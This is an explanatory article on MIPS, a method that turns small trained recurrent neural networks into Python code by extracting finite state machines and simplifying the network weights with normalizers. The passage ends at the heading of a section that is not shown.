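# Converting small trained recurrent networks into Python code

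## What does it mean to turn a recurrent network into a program?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Small RNNs can learn simple algorithms from examples, such as adding two binary numbers or keeping a running total. Training produces numerical weights, and a person can read all of them without being able to tell which algorithm they carry out.

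Researchers have worked for decades on recovering such algorithms in readable form. One method, MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), writes them as Python code. Mechanistic interpretability examines a network's internals to learn how it computes its answers, and program synthesis is the automatic writing of programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, tried MIPS on 62 small tasks and obtained a correct program for 32 of them.

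### Two equations and a memory

The networks that MIPS works on obey two equations:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input at step i and yᵢ is the output at the same step. The hidden state hᵢ is a list of numbers that serves as the network's memory after that step. ("Hidden" means only that it is neither input nor output.) The update function f computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input. The readout function g computes the output from the hidden state.

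A run starts with a hidden state of all zeros. The network applies f to those zeros and the first input to get h₁, then applies g to h₁ to get the first output. Next it applies f to h₁ and the second input, and so on to the end of the sequence. The functions f and g stay the same at every step, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs only through the hidden state. If two different input histories lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network will produce the same outputs for the same later inputs.

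In MIPS, f and g are small neural networks without memory. Each one multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up with a constant offset. Some pass the results through further layers, replacing negative numbers with zero between layers. Training sets the weights without anyone supplying a procedure for solving the task. The weights start at random values, and training compares the network's outputs with the right answers, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times.

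### What a network that adds has to remember

Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, and their columns are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The schoolbook method for adding them is the one children learn for decimal numbers. Begin at the ones column and add the two digits, plus any carry from the column before. Write 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even, and carry a 1 to the next column if the total is 2 or more. For 6 + 7, or 0110 + 0111, it goes like this:

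| Column | Digit of 6 | Digit of 7 | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From the eights column up to the ones, the written digits are 1101, which is 13.

Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add two binary numbers in ten columns. At each step, the network receives one digit from each number, starting with the ones column, and returns one digit of the sum. The output has no place for a carry out of the tenth column, so sums of 1,024 or more lose their leading digit. The training examples consist of the two numbers and their sum. They don't include the carries or indicate that carries exist.

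Still, a network that always gets the sum right must store the carry information in some form. Suppose one pair of numbers has just produced a carry and another has not, and the next two digits are 0 and 0 in both cases. The correct output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The inputs at this step are the same, so the hidden states have to differ.

This argument does not determine how the network stores the information. One number in the hidden state might be a clean 0 or 1 that stands for the carry, or the carry might be spread across several numbers. The hidden state might hold the column's total, from 0 to 3, which determines the carry. Or it might retain more of the earlier digits than it needs, and f would compute the carry from them at each step. All of these networks would return the same sums.

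Michaud and colleagues report that the weights of their trained networks typically look random, even after a search for the smallest network that works, so it can be hard to find the program by reading the weights. This is despite how small the networks can be. The smallest one they found for addition has 33 adjustable numbers by a direct count: its hidden state is two numbers, the middle layer of f has four units, and the readout g has no middle layer.

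Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. If we double the first number of an RNN's hidden state at every step and halve every weight that multiplies that number, the outputs do not change. More generally, we can replace the hidden state h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix (a mixing of the numbers that can be undone), and build the reverse mixing into the parts of f and g that take h as input. Training starts from random weights, so which of these infinitely many versions it reaches is more or less a matter of chance. A carry that is 0 or 1 in one version may be 0.37 or −1.92 in another.

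### What counts as a program

The two equations already describe a loop, which in outline looks like this:

```
h = starting state
for x in inputs:
    h = f(h, x)
    output g(h)
```

The network already has the loop, so the work is to replace f and g, which consist of many multiplications by unexplained decimals, with a few readable operations on bits or whole numbers. For addition, one such operation would be "the next carry is 1 if the two digits and the old carry add up to more than 1", and the program that MIPS extracted from its addition network contains a rule of this kind.

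The program should be short. A file listing all 1,048,576 ordered pairs of ten-digit binary numbers with their sums would behave just like the network, but it would not explain how the sums are calculated, and it would be useless for eleven-digit numbers. A loop of a dozen lines shows the method, and one small edit extends it to longer numbers.

Michaud and colleagues judge whether a program has "the same behaviour" as a network by comparing both with a dataset. If the network gets every example right, the program should too. The program need not reproduce the tiny errors in the network's outputs, which are decimals close to 0 or 1, while the program's outputs are exact. They consider the program easier to interpret than the network, more precise, and open to formal proof.

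The MIPS paper also requires the conversion to happen "without human inspection". According to the paper, earlier interpretability work typically had a person study one network at a time, and at best it produced pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program that no computer can run. MIPS has to turn the weights into working Python by itself. People chose the permitted operations and error thresholds beforehand, but nobody looks at the individual network and guesses what it is doing.

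### Programs from examples

MIPS belongs to a branch of program synthesis called programming by example, in which the desired program is described only by a set of inputs and their correct outputs. The best-known product of this kind is FlashFill in Microsoft Excel. A user retypes a few names in the format they want, and Excel infers the rule and applies it to the rest of the column. According to *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), the attraction is that users can specify what a program should do without understanding how it does it.

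Examples alone cannot determine a program. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, point out that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs, which disagree on inputs outside the set. For example, in binary, neither 1 + 2 = 3 nor 4 + 1 = 5 has a column with two 1s, so neither needs a carry. A program that writes 1 wherever exactly one of the two digits is 1, and 0 elsewhere, fits both sums but gives 0 for 1 + 1.

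Choosing a program therefore requires something besides the examples. Older systems restricted the choice to programs in a small purpose-built language. Chan and Cotterell use a language model to assess which programs are plausible, then ask for the correct output on the inputs that best distinguish the remaining candidates. On the CodeARC benchmark, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over the language model alone. MIPS relies on many examples and a preference for simplicity. It searches for the smallest network that solves the task, and later for the shortest formulas that describe the network.

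Whether a trained RNN already counts as a solution depends on how one defines the problem. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), the solver receives some input-output pairs from an unknown program and must predict its output for one new input. A network that adds correctly can pass that test, but with MIPS the end product must be source code.

Michaud and colleagues call their approach "search-free". Many synthesis methods search through a space of possible programs, whereas in MIPS the learning takes place while the network trains. The label is slightly overstated, because MIPS does search at the end, when it tries out formulas for f and g. But it searches for one short formula at a time, which is a far smaller space than that of whole programs.

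### From one formula to a loop

Searching for those formulas is a case of symbolic regression. Ordinary regression starts with a chosen type of formula, such as a straight line, and finds the numbers that best fit the data. Symbolic regression also searches for the type of formula. Given the pairs 1→2, 2→5, 3→10 and 4→17, it should try combinations of operations such as addition and multiplication and find x² + 1. It is closely related to programming by example, and *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) lists it among that field's applications, alongside spreadsheet automation and list processing. Scientists use symbolic regression to find compact laws in measurements.

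A single formula is an awkward way to describe addition, however. Write a₀, a₁, a₂ for the digits of one number, starting from the ones column, and b₀, b₁, b₂ for the digits of the other. The first digit of the sum is a₀ XOR b₀, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The second digit is a₁ XOR b₁ XOR (a₀ AND b₀). The third is already

a₂ XOR b₂ XOR ((a₁ AND b₁) OR ((a₁ XOR b₁) AND a₀ AND b₀))

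and by the tenth column the formula depends on all twenty input digits. Each column needs its own formula, longer than the last, and a table of data for the tenth column alone would have over a million rows. With a loop and one remembered bit, the same two short rules serve every column. The rule for the carry has three inputs, each 0 or 1, so its complete table has eight rows.

This is the sense in which Michaud and colleagues say MIPS generalizes symbolic regression from formulas to programs with loops. They add that such programs are in principle Turing-complete, meaning able to express anything a computer can compute. That is true of loops in general, but the loops MIPS writes are much more limited, since they run once per input element and then stop.

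However, ordinary symbolic regression needs data for the function to be found, and the examples contain only the input and output digits, not the carries. The trained network can supply the missing data because its hidden states record whatever it stores between steps. If we can read those states as bits or whole numbers, f and g become small tables, and finding a formula for a small table is feasible.

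### The origin and outline of MIPS

MIPS came out of the group of Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who conceived the project. The ten authors worked at MIT and Harvard. The preprint by Michaud, Liao and colleagues (February 2024) had the subtitle "program synthesis via mechanistic interpretability". The journal *Entropy* published the final version in December 2024, with the subtitle changed to "Distilling Machine-Learned Algorithms into Code". The method has four steps:

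1. Train RNNs of various sizes on examples of the task, and keep the smallest one found that answers a large batch of test examples perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights by removing the arbitrary mixing that training left in them, while preserving the network's behaviour.
3. Extract a finite state machine, a device with a fixed set of states and a table of what follows what, by matching each hidden state to a group of bits or whole numbers.
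4. Find short formulas that reproduce the resulting tables for f and g, and insert them into a ready-made Python loop.

Michaud and colleagues called this work a "modest first step" in the preprint. In the journal version, they present MIPS as a proof of concept and add that the motivation "is not to outcompete other program synthesis methods". They aimed to show that fully automatic extraction is possible at all. They acknowledge that language models, which typically train on huge amounts of public code, can write complicated programs well outside the class of tasks that MIPS can attempt. MIPS uses no human-written code as training data, so the algorithm it returns has to come from the network.

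## When does a trained recurrent network behave like a finite state machine?

The table of a finite state machine lists the next state for every combination of current state and input. In the version that suits RNNs, each state also has its own output.

Parity makes a good small example. The machine reads bits one at a time, and after each bit it should output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Two states are enough:

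| Current state | Output | Next state if the input is 0 | Next state if the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1 the machine moves to Odd, Even, Even and Odd, so it outputs 1, 0, 0, 1. It does not record how many ones there were or where they appeared. The two right-hand columns correspond to the update function f, and the output column to the readout function g. If the hidden states of a trained RNN fall into two groups that follow this table, the table can replace the network.

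### Why the premise is trivial for short inputs

MIPS is based on Michaud and colleagues' premise that an RNN trained on discrete data, such as whole numbers or pixel colours, "will be a finite state machine". For inputs of limited length, this is true of any RNN, whatever it has learned, because each input history leads to exactly one hidden state and there are only finitely many histories. Sequences of up to ten bits have 2,047 possible histories (1 empty, 2 of one bit, 4 of two bits, and so on up to 1,024 of ten bits), so the network can have at most 2,047 hidden states. For ten-column binary addition, where the input at each step is one of four digit pairs, the limit is 1,398,101.

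A machine with a separate state for every history is a branching tree. It is effectively a lookup table of the training examples, so if those examples are at most ten bits long, it has no entry for an eleventh bit.

Without a limit on length, the premise can fail. A network that adds each input to its single hidden number will reach new states for as long as the total grows. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, accordingly describe an RNN as a "deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine". (Computers store numbers with limited precision, so strictly speaking the states do run out. But 100 hidden numbers of 32 bits each allow 2³²⁰⁰ of them.)

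A trained recurrent network behaves like a finite state machine when training has brought the hidden states of many different input histories so close together that they form only a few groups, and when the current group and the next input consistently determine the next group.

### How training merges states

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained an RNN with a 100-number hidden state on the parity of every bit sequence up to length ten, and extracted a state machine from it at each stage of training. They ran all the training sequences through the network and made each resulting hidden state a state of the machine. They treated two hidden states as one if the distance between them was less than a hundredth of the standard deviation of all the hidden states. To fill in the transition table, they fed the network a 0 and a 1 from each state and recorded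 the next state.

At first the machine had few states and its outputs were random, because the network's small initial weights kept all hidden states near each other. It then grew into a complete tree, with the network in effect memorizing each sequence separately. Around the time the training error reached zero, the states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. At that point the error on longer sequences fell suddenly, for all lengths at once. Van Rossem and Saxe tested the network on sequences of up to 10,000 bits, a thousand times longer than any in training, and it still got them right.

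This is surprising, because training only rewards correct answers on the short sequences. Van Rossem and Saxe explain it by continuity, meaning that a small change in a hidden state causes only a small change in the output. If two input histories require the same outputs from now on, and the network already handles one of them correctly, then moving the other's hidden state towards the first one's also moves its output towards the right answer. Bringing the two states together can therefore be the quickest way to reduce the error.

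They turned this idea into a small mathematical model of two nearby hidden states. In the model, the squared distance between them at the end of training is

A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the correct outputs differ after the two histories, averaged over all the continuations in the training data. A is the squared distance at the start minus a term that grows with the number of continuations. If the correct outputs ever differ, B is above zero and so is the final distance, which means that the states stay apart. If the outputs always agree, B is zero, and the distance shrinks to zero provided that A is negative. With rough estimates for the starting values, this second condition becomes

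C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

where N is the number of continuations, n the length of the shortest one, and m the length of the shorter of the two histories. G is the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, which is below 1 if the initial weights are small, and C is an unknown constant. Because G is below 1, the right-hand side grows as m grows. Merging should therefore require long enough histories, enough data and small enough initial weights.

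In the experiments, all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged belonged to histories that agreed on every future output. Short histories tended to keep their own states, so the final machine had far more states than the two it needed. Van Rossem and Saxe then applied Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure for joining states that no future input can distinguish, and obtained the two-state parity machine.

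They also varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network in this comparison learned its training set, but those with too little data or too large initial weights kept the tree and did no better than guessing on sequences of 100 bits. Past a sharp boundary in these two settings, the networks got every test sequence right. So perfect accuracy on short sequences is poor evidence that a network has become a small state machine. This matters for MIPS, whose tasks use lists of 10 or 20 elements.

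Once the extracted machine is finite, it determines the output for inputs of any length. According to van Rossem and Saxe, it must match the parity machine on every input if the training data include all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states the task requires. This assumes that input histories have merged only if they belong in the same state. Parity makes this easier because the current output already reveals the correct state. In binary addition, two histories can require the same digit now but have different carries, and the difference appears only in a later digit. Still, van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for randomly generated machines with up to seven states, and for a network that used a different nonlinear function.

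The model treats the two hidden states and their outputs as freely adjustable, although in a real RNN the same weights produce all of them. It also ignores noise and the influence of other states. It explains how merging can happen, but we can't use it to predict whether it will happen in a particular network.

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) reported an earlier sign of merging. The networks learned to judge whether strings of a's and b's obey one of the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven rules such as "never three a's in a row". When training continued after a network was already perfect, its hidden states became more compressed, and the correct machine became easier to extract.

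Merrill and Tsilivis also summarize a theoretical reason to expect finite states. Many RNNs pass their hidden numbers through tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. As the weights grow, the results move towards −1 or 1, and a list of d numbers that are each −1 or 1 can take at most 2ᵈ values. However, MIPS doesn't limit its hidden numbers this way, so the argument does not cover its networks. It also doesn't cover LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are RNNs with a separate memory channel. LSTMs can learn to count, and unlimited counting requires unlimited states.

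### When noise does the computing

An RNN can also appear to switch between states without having a separate resting place for each one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained RNNs to imitate hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a few states, switches between them at random, and at each step emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state. The RNNs learned to turn random input numbers into symbol sequences with the same statistics as the hidden Markov models' output.

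When the researchers switched off the noise input, the hidden state always settled at the same point. The network therefore did not have one stable point per state, with the noise knocking it from one to another, as one might expect. With the noise on, the hidden state travelled around closed loops. It lingered in slow regions, where the most likely symbol typically stayed the same for more than eight steps, then drifted into an unstable zone and crossed quickly to the next slow region.

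In the network that imitated a two-state process, two groups of three units started these crossings. Torre and colleagues called these units "kick neurons". When they silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise that reached them through other units, the network got stuck in one region. When they doubled the kick neurons' activity, the hidden state overshot the next region. The network needed the noise to move between regions, so a program that left it out would not behave like the network.

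Counting clusters would also mislead here. When the number of states in one family of processes increased from two to five, the networks did not form additional slow regions. The finer distinctions came from how the readout converted positions on the loop into probabilities.

This shows that we cannot infer discrete memory from discrete-looking behaviour. It does not directly contradict the MIPS premise, which is about discrete inputs, because the inputs here were continuous random numbers. But in practice, discrete inputs do not guarantee discrete memory either. Michaud and colleagues report that some of their networks stored information in continuous variables, and MIPS failed on them.

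### Earlier ways of extracting a machine

In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues trace the field back to 1989, when researchers noticed that the hidden states of a simple RNN cluster in a way that resembles a state machine. It is hard to decide which hidden states count as the same. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles proposed dividing the range of each hidden number into equal intervals and treating every cell as a state. They demonstrated this with 8 hidden numbers. With 50 numbers and only two intervals each, there are 2⁵⁰ cells, about a quadrillion. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on networks that had learned ten-state machines, they could not extract a complete machine within 1,000 seconds, and the partial ones often had over 60,000 states.

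Clustering the recorded hidden states avoids the empty cells. One common method is k-means, in which the user chooses the number of centres, K. The algorithm assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each group becomes a state of the finite state machine, the network's transitions between groups fill in the transition table, and a final step merges redundant states.

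The weak point is the choice of K. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out that if K is too small, hidden states that should be separate end up in the same group, so the same state and input may lead to different next states. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) reports 130 extractions for each Tomita language, with K between 3 and 15. On average, 75% of them produced the correct machine, from 50% for the third language to 100% for the first.

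Weiss and colleagues took another route and let an algorithm question the network. The algorithm, L*, dates from 1987 and builds a state machine from the answers to two kinds of question:

- Does this string belong to the language? To answer, one runs the network on the string.
- Is this proposed machine correct, and if not, which string does it get wrong? Nobody can check infinitely many strings, so this answer has to be approximate.

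For the approximation, the method builds a second, rough machine by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, starting with just one. It compares this machine with the one that L* proposes. If the two disagree about a string, the method runs the network on that string to see which is wrong. If the proposed machine is wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them. It therefore adds detail only when a string shows that the regions are too coarse, and nobody has to choose K.

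The method recovered the correct machine for all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each. It also exposed networks that had not learned their target language despite high test scores. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted some strings without an @ sign. It could not find a small machine that described this network, probably because there was none. Even when the two machines agree, the network may still differ from them on some strings.

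### Why a list of states is not enough

These methods produce a list of states and a table of transitions. This output is nearly a program for parity, but it can be useless for a task that involves larger numbers.

A network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers in a list, each between 0 and 99, has to store all five, because each one leaves the sum at a different time. There are 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations. Merging redundant states doesn't reduce this number, because any two combinations lead to different outputs now or within the next few steps. With 100 possible inputs for each state, the state machine's transition table needs a trillion entries. The training data could not fill it. The longest MIPS training runs have 20,000 steps with 4,096 lists each, so lists of 20 numbers produce at most about 1.6 billion hidden states.

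A program needs only five variables. Michaud and colleagues extracted one for this task that works like this, where x is the new number:

```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
output = next_a + next_b + next_c + next_d + next_e
```

Each number moves one place along, and the oldest drops out. Storing ten numbers would take five more variables in the program, but it would make the list of states ten billion times longer.

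Unlike earlier automaton extraction methods, MIPS aims at what Michaud and colleagues call "factoring network hidden states into discrete variables" and at writing the transitions as formulas. In their addition network, about 10,000 recorded hidden states form four tight clusters. An ordinary extraction method would number the clusters 1 to 4 and list sixteen transitions. MIPS treats them as the four combinations of two bits, the digit to output and the carry, and looks for a rule for each bit. For larger numbers, its integer autoencoder looks for a regular grid among the hidden states and gives each point whole-number coordinates.

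Variables can also describe machines with infinitely many states. A running total has no upper limit if the list can be arbitrarily long, so no finite table can describe it, but one variable and the rule "add the new number" can. However, a formula makes predictions about states that never occurred in the data, and the network may not follow the formula there, even if it does on every recorded state.

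## How is the network trained and simplified before it is read?

Before MIPS can extract a program, it needs a network that solves the task and is small enough to read. Michaud and colleagues describe the size of a network with five whole numbers:

| Setting | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the hidden state | n | 1 to 128 |
| Layers in the update function f | d_f | 1 to 3 |
| Units in each middle layer of f | w_f | 1 to 256 |
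| Layers in the readout function g | d_g | 1 to 3 |
| Units in each middle layer of g | w_g | 1 to 256 |

This gives 75,497,472 combinations. A function with only one layer has no middle layer, so its width setting has no effect. Such a function is affine, meaning it only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results to a constant.

### Searching for the smallest network

The researchers rank the sizes by comparing their settings in this order: d_g, d_f, n, w_g, w_f. A setting matters only if all the earlier ones are equal, as in alphabetical order. Any network with an affine readout therefore ranks ahead of any network without one.

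This order favours networks that suit the later steps, since affine functions are easy to analyse and a short hidden state usually means few variables in the program. The chosen network can still have many weights. For the parity of the last two bits, the search returned a network with one hidden number and 229 units in f, for a total of 919 adjustable numbers. The network for the parity of the last three bits has only 35 adjustable numbers, because it uses two hidden numbers and needs only five units.

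Nobody can train 75 million networks, so the search samples them. It starts at rank 65,536. Counting from zero, all the earlier ranks describe the same network, with one hidden number and no middle layers, because the widths have no effect there. Rank 65,536 is the first with two hidden numbers. (The paper writes this size as (1, 1, 2, 1, 1), which fits if the settings are in order of priority.)

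At each rank, the researchers train five networks from different random starting weights. If none of them passes the test, they increase the rank "by 2^(1/4)". This presumably means multiplying it by about 1.19, in which case about 40 ranks would span the whole range. Once a rank works, they use a binary search to look for the lowest one that does, repeatedly testing a rank halfway down the remaining range and keeping the half that should contain the answer.

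The binary search finds a small network, but not necessarily the smallest. Binary search is reliable only if every size above a working size also works, which is not true here because a network with a higher rank can have a narrower middle layer. Training can also fail by chance.

For example, the search missed a network that ranks lower than the one it returned for Abs_Diff, the task of computing the absolute difference between the current number and the previous one. The returned network has a middle layer in g, but an affine readout is enough if f has four units in its middle layer. Two of these units compute the absolute difference, and the other two pass on the current number.

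Still, the sizes often make sense. To output the number from k steps back, a network has to store that number and all the later ones, and the search found a hidden state of exactly that size, n = k + 1, for each of these tasks. In the journal version's table, 17 of the 62 networks have a single hidden number, although the text gives 16. The largest hidden state has 81 numbers and is for a task that converts a row of grey pixels to black and white.

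### What counts as a correct answer

Training runs for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, with 4,096 examples per step. It uses Adam, a standard method that adapts the size of each weight's adjustments. The quantity it reduces, called the loss, is

½ log(1 + (x − y)²)

where x and y are the network's output and the right answer. For small errors, this is almost the same as half the squared error. For large errors, it grows much more slowly: an error of 100 gives a loss of about 4.6, while its square is 10,000. A few large errors therefore cannot dominate an adjustment. Michaud and colleagues found that training was more stable with this loss than with the ordinary squared error.

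A network passes if it gets every answer right in a single test batch of 65,536 examples. Its outputs are decimals, while the right answers are whole numbers. Some networks with 100% accuracy have published losses well above zero, which makes sense only if an output counts as correct when it rounds to the right whole number.

The OR task shows how much room this leaves. The network receives two bits, s and t, and should output 1 if at least one of them is 1. An affine function can't do this exactly. The output should rise by 1 when the first 1 appears and then stay the same when the second appears, but an affine function of s + t rises by the same amount each time. The best it can do is

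0.25 + 0.5(s + t)

| s + t | Output | Right answer | Error | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 | +0.25 | 1 |

The output is wrong by 0.25 on every input, yet it always rounds to the right answer. The loss is ½ log(1 + 0.25²) = 0.0303, the same loss the researchers report for OR. They also report that the network has no middle layers, so it very probably learned this straight line. For AND, the line −0.25 + 0.5(s + t) works in the same way and has the same loss, which also matches the published value. No straight line works for XOR, where the right answers are 0, 1 and 0 when s + t is 0, 1 and 2, and the search returned a network with a middle layer of two units.

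A loss of this size does not always mean that the network has the wrong kind of formula. The network that adds the last seven numbers has a loss of 0.0301, so its outputs are typically off by about 0.25 too. But this task is affine, and the network could in principle do it perfectly. Its weights are just slightly inaccurate. (Rounding also plays a part in the majority tasks, on which MIPS failed.)

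### Which function has the middle layer?

The next steps depend on whether f is affine, and the two versions of the paper differ on this. According to the table in the preprint by Michaud and colleagues, f is affine in 61 of the 62 networks, and the middle layers are nearly always in g. The journal version swaps these columns.

The journal version is almost certainly right. The program extracted for binary addition calculates the carry in the update, with the rule `b+c+d>1`, and its readout just copies a variable. The program for absolute values also applies `abs` in the update. The search tries to keep g affine before trying the same for f, so we should expect most middle layers to be in f.

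The parity task provides a firmer check. Its network has one hidden number. If f were affine, the update would be

next h = wh + vx + b

Suppose the network uses two different values of h, E for even and O for odd. An input of 0 must leave both unchanged, which requires w = 1 and b = 0. An input of 1 must turn E into O and O into E, so v would have to equal both O − E and E − O, which is possible only if E and O are the same.

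A network might avoid this by using more than two values and leaving the rest of the computation to g, but g has only two units in the preprint's table. If the update is affine, we can start from the ten-bit sequence with the lowest final h and flip one bit at a time so that h never falls. Each flip changes the parity, so the output would have to cross 0.5 ten times as h rises. With two units, g has at most three straight pieces, so it can cross 0.5 at most three times.

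With the columns in the right order, f is affine in 24 of the 62 networks. Both versions still contain one error from the mix-up. The main text says the second of the five simplification steps below applies when g is affine, but the derivation and the appendix require f to be affine.

### Many networks with the same behaviour

If f is affine, we can write the network as

hᵢ = Whᵢ₋₁ + Vxᵢ + b

yᵢ = G(Uhᵢ + c)

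W, V and U are matrices (tables of weights), b and c are constant offsets, and G is whatever remains of the readout. Mixing the hidden numbers with an invertible matrix A, as described earlier, requires matching changes to these weights. Let h′ = Ah be the new hidden state. Multiplying the first equation by A gives

h′ᵢ = AWhᵢ₋₁ + AVxᵢ + Ab

Since hᵢ₋₁ = A⁻¹h′ᵢ₋₁, this becomes

h′ᵢ = (AWA⁻¹)h′ᵢ₋₁ + (AV)xᵢ + Ab

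and the readout becomes

yᵢ = G(UA⁻¹h′ᵢ + c)

The network keeps the same form, with W replaced by AWA⁻¹, V by AV, b by Ab and U by UA⁻¹, and its outputs do not change. The starting state is still all zeros, because multiplying a list of zeros by A gives zeros.

The same trick works if f has middle layers. We then build A⁻¹ into its first layer and A into its last.

MIPS uses this freedom to choose an A that makes the weights simple. To do this, it always applies the same five procedures, which Michaud and colleagues call normalizers, in the same order.

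### The five normalizers

The first normalizer, whitening, puts the hidden numbers on a common scale. MIPS runs the training data through the network, records the hidden states, and calculates the average product of each pair of hidden numbers. These averages form a matrix C, and the transformation is A = C^(−1/2). Afterwards, each hidden number has an average square of 1, and the average product of any two different numbers is 0. MIPS leaves directions in which C is below 0.1 unchanged, because stretching them would mostly magnify noise. Whitening serves only to make the next calculation more accurate, and that calculation undoes it.

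That calculation brings W into Jordan normal form. Ideally W would become diagonal, with zeros everywhere except on the line from top left to bottom right. Each hidden number would then depend only on its own previous value and the input. The diagonal entries are the eigenvalues of W.

Some matrices can't be made diagonal, including those that pass numbers along a chain. They can still be put in Jordan form, where W consists of square blocks along its diagonal, each with one eigenvalue repeated on the block's diagonal and ones just above it. A block with eigenvalue 0 is a chain in which each number moves one place per step and drops out at the end. A 2×2 block with eigenvalue 1 keeps running totals. Several benchmark tasks need such a block because they simulate a moving object, whose velocity adds to its position at each step while the force adds to its velocity.

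Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs. MIPS replaces each pair with a 2×2 block of real numbers. The block treats two hidden numbers as the coordinates of a point, which it rotates around the origin and may also move closer or farther away. In the task that simulates a spring, the block rotates the point by a sixth of a turn.

The Toeplitz, de-biasing and quantization steps tidy up the remaining weights. Take a network that adds the last two numbers. Suppose W is already in Jordan form and the equations are

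```
next h1 = h2 + 3x + 7
next h2 = 2x
y       = 0.5*h1 - 0.25*h2 - 3.5
```

This network is correct, but the input x appears twice, with odd factors. The Toeplitz normalizer uses the fact that some transformations leave a Jordan block unchanged. They are the matrices with zeros below the diagonal and equal entries along each diagonal, known as upper-triangular Toeplitz matrices. MIPS chooses one that makes the input enter the block at a single place with a factor of 1. In this case, the new h1 is 0.5 times the old h1 minus 0.75 times the old h2, and the new h2 is half the old one:

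```
next h1 = h2 + 3.5
next h2 = x
y       = h1 + h2 - 3.5
```

The calculation divides by the factor that multiplies x in the block's last number, here 2. If no input has a factor above 0.0001 there, MIPS skips this step for the block.

De-biasing then removes the 3.5. The update never uses h1, so an offset in h1 affects the current output and nothing later. MIPS can delete it from the update and correct the readout to match:

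```
next h1 = h2
next h2 = x
y       = h1 + h2
```

In general, MIPS looks for directions of the hidden state that W shrinks to less than a tenth of their length.

In a trained network, the ones and zeros in these equations would be numbers such as 0.997 and 0.002. Quantization rounds every weight and offset within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. For some simple tasks, this turns all the weights and offsets into whole numbers. Others require values that are not whole numbers, such as the factors 0.5 and 0.866 in a rotation by a sixth of a turn.

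### Is the behaviour really unchanged?

Jordan form is difficult to calculate for a trained network because tiny changes in W can alter it completely. Michaud and colleagues give this example:

```
W = | 0  1 |
    | δ  0 |
```

If δ is exactly 0, W is already in Jordan form and describes a chain of two numbers. For any other δ, W has two different eigenvalues, √δ and −√δ, and its Jordan form is diagonal. Converting W to this form requires dividing by 2√δ, so the new coordinates contain factors of 50 when δ is 0.0001 and 500 when δ is 0.000001. Training never produces an exact zero, so an exact calculation would always give the diagonal form, with its large factors, and hide the chain.

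The researchers therefore want their algorithm to treat δ as zero whenever it is between −0.7 and 0.7. This seems very generous for a matrix whose other entries are 0 and 1. (The steps they list are stricter in this example. They merge eigenvalues only if these are within 0.7 of each other, which here requires δ to be below about 0.12.)

A large threshold probably makes sense because a tiny training error can move the eigenvalues a long way, though the paper does not give a reason. In a chain of five numbers, a stray weight of 0.001 from the end back to the start moves all five eigenvalues from 0 to a distance of about 0.25, the fifth root of 0.001. A small threshold would then break up the chain. The correct eigenvalues in these tasks are usually well separated, such as 0 for a chain and 1 for a running total, so a large threshold seldom merges the wrong ones.

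The threshold only affects which A the algorithm chooses, and every invertible A preserves the network's behaviour exactly. If δ is 0.1 and the algorithm treats it as zero, the 0.1 stays in W and the network still uses it. The outputs would change only if MIPS then replaced it with zero, and the published steps end with the transformation and don't include that replacement.

De-biasing and quantization are less exact. If W shrinks a direction to a twentieth of its length instead of to zero, an offset of 7 in that direction still adds 0.35 to the next hidden state, and de-biasing removes that 0.35. Changing a weight by 0.01 through rounding changes the result by 0.99 if the input is 99, which is enough to change the answer. Rounding often corrects a training error, but it isn't guaranteed to. As a final safeguard, Michaud and colleagues count a task as solved only if the finished program is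 100% accurate.

When f has middle layers, as it does in 38 of the 62 networks, MIPS ignores the step that replaces negative numbers with zero when it calculates W. The change of coordinates is still exact, but the matrix it simplifies does not describe the real update.

### One task with and without normalizers

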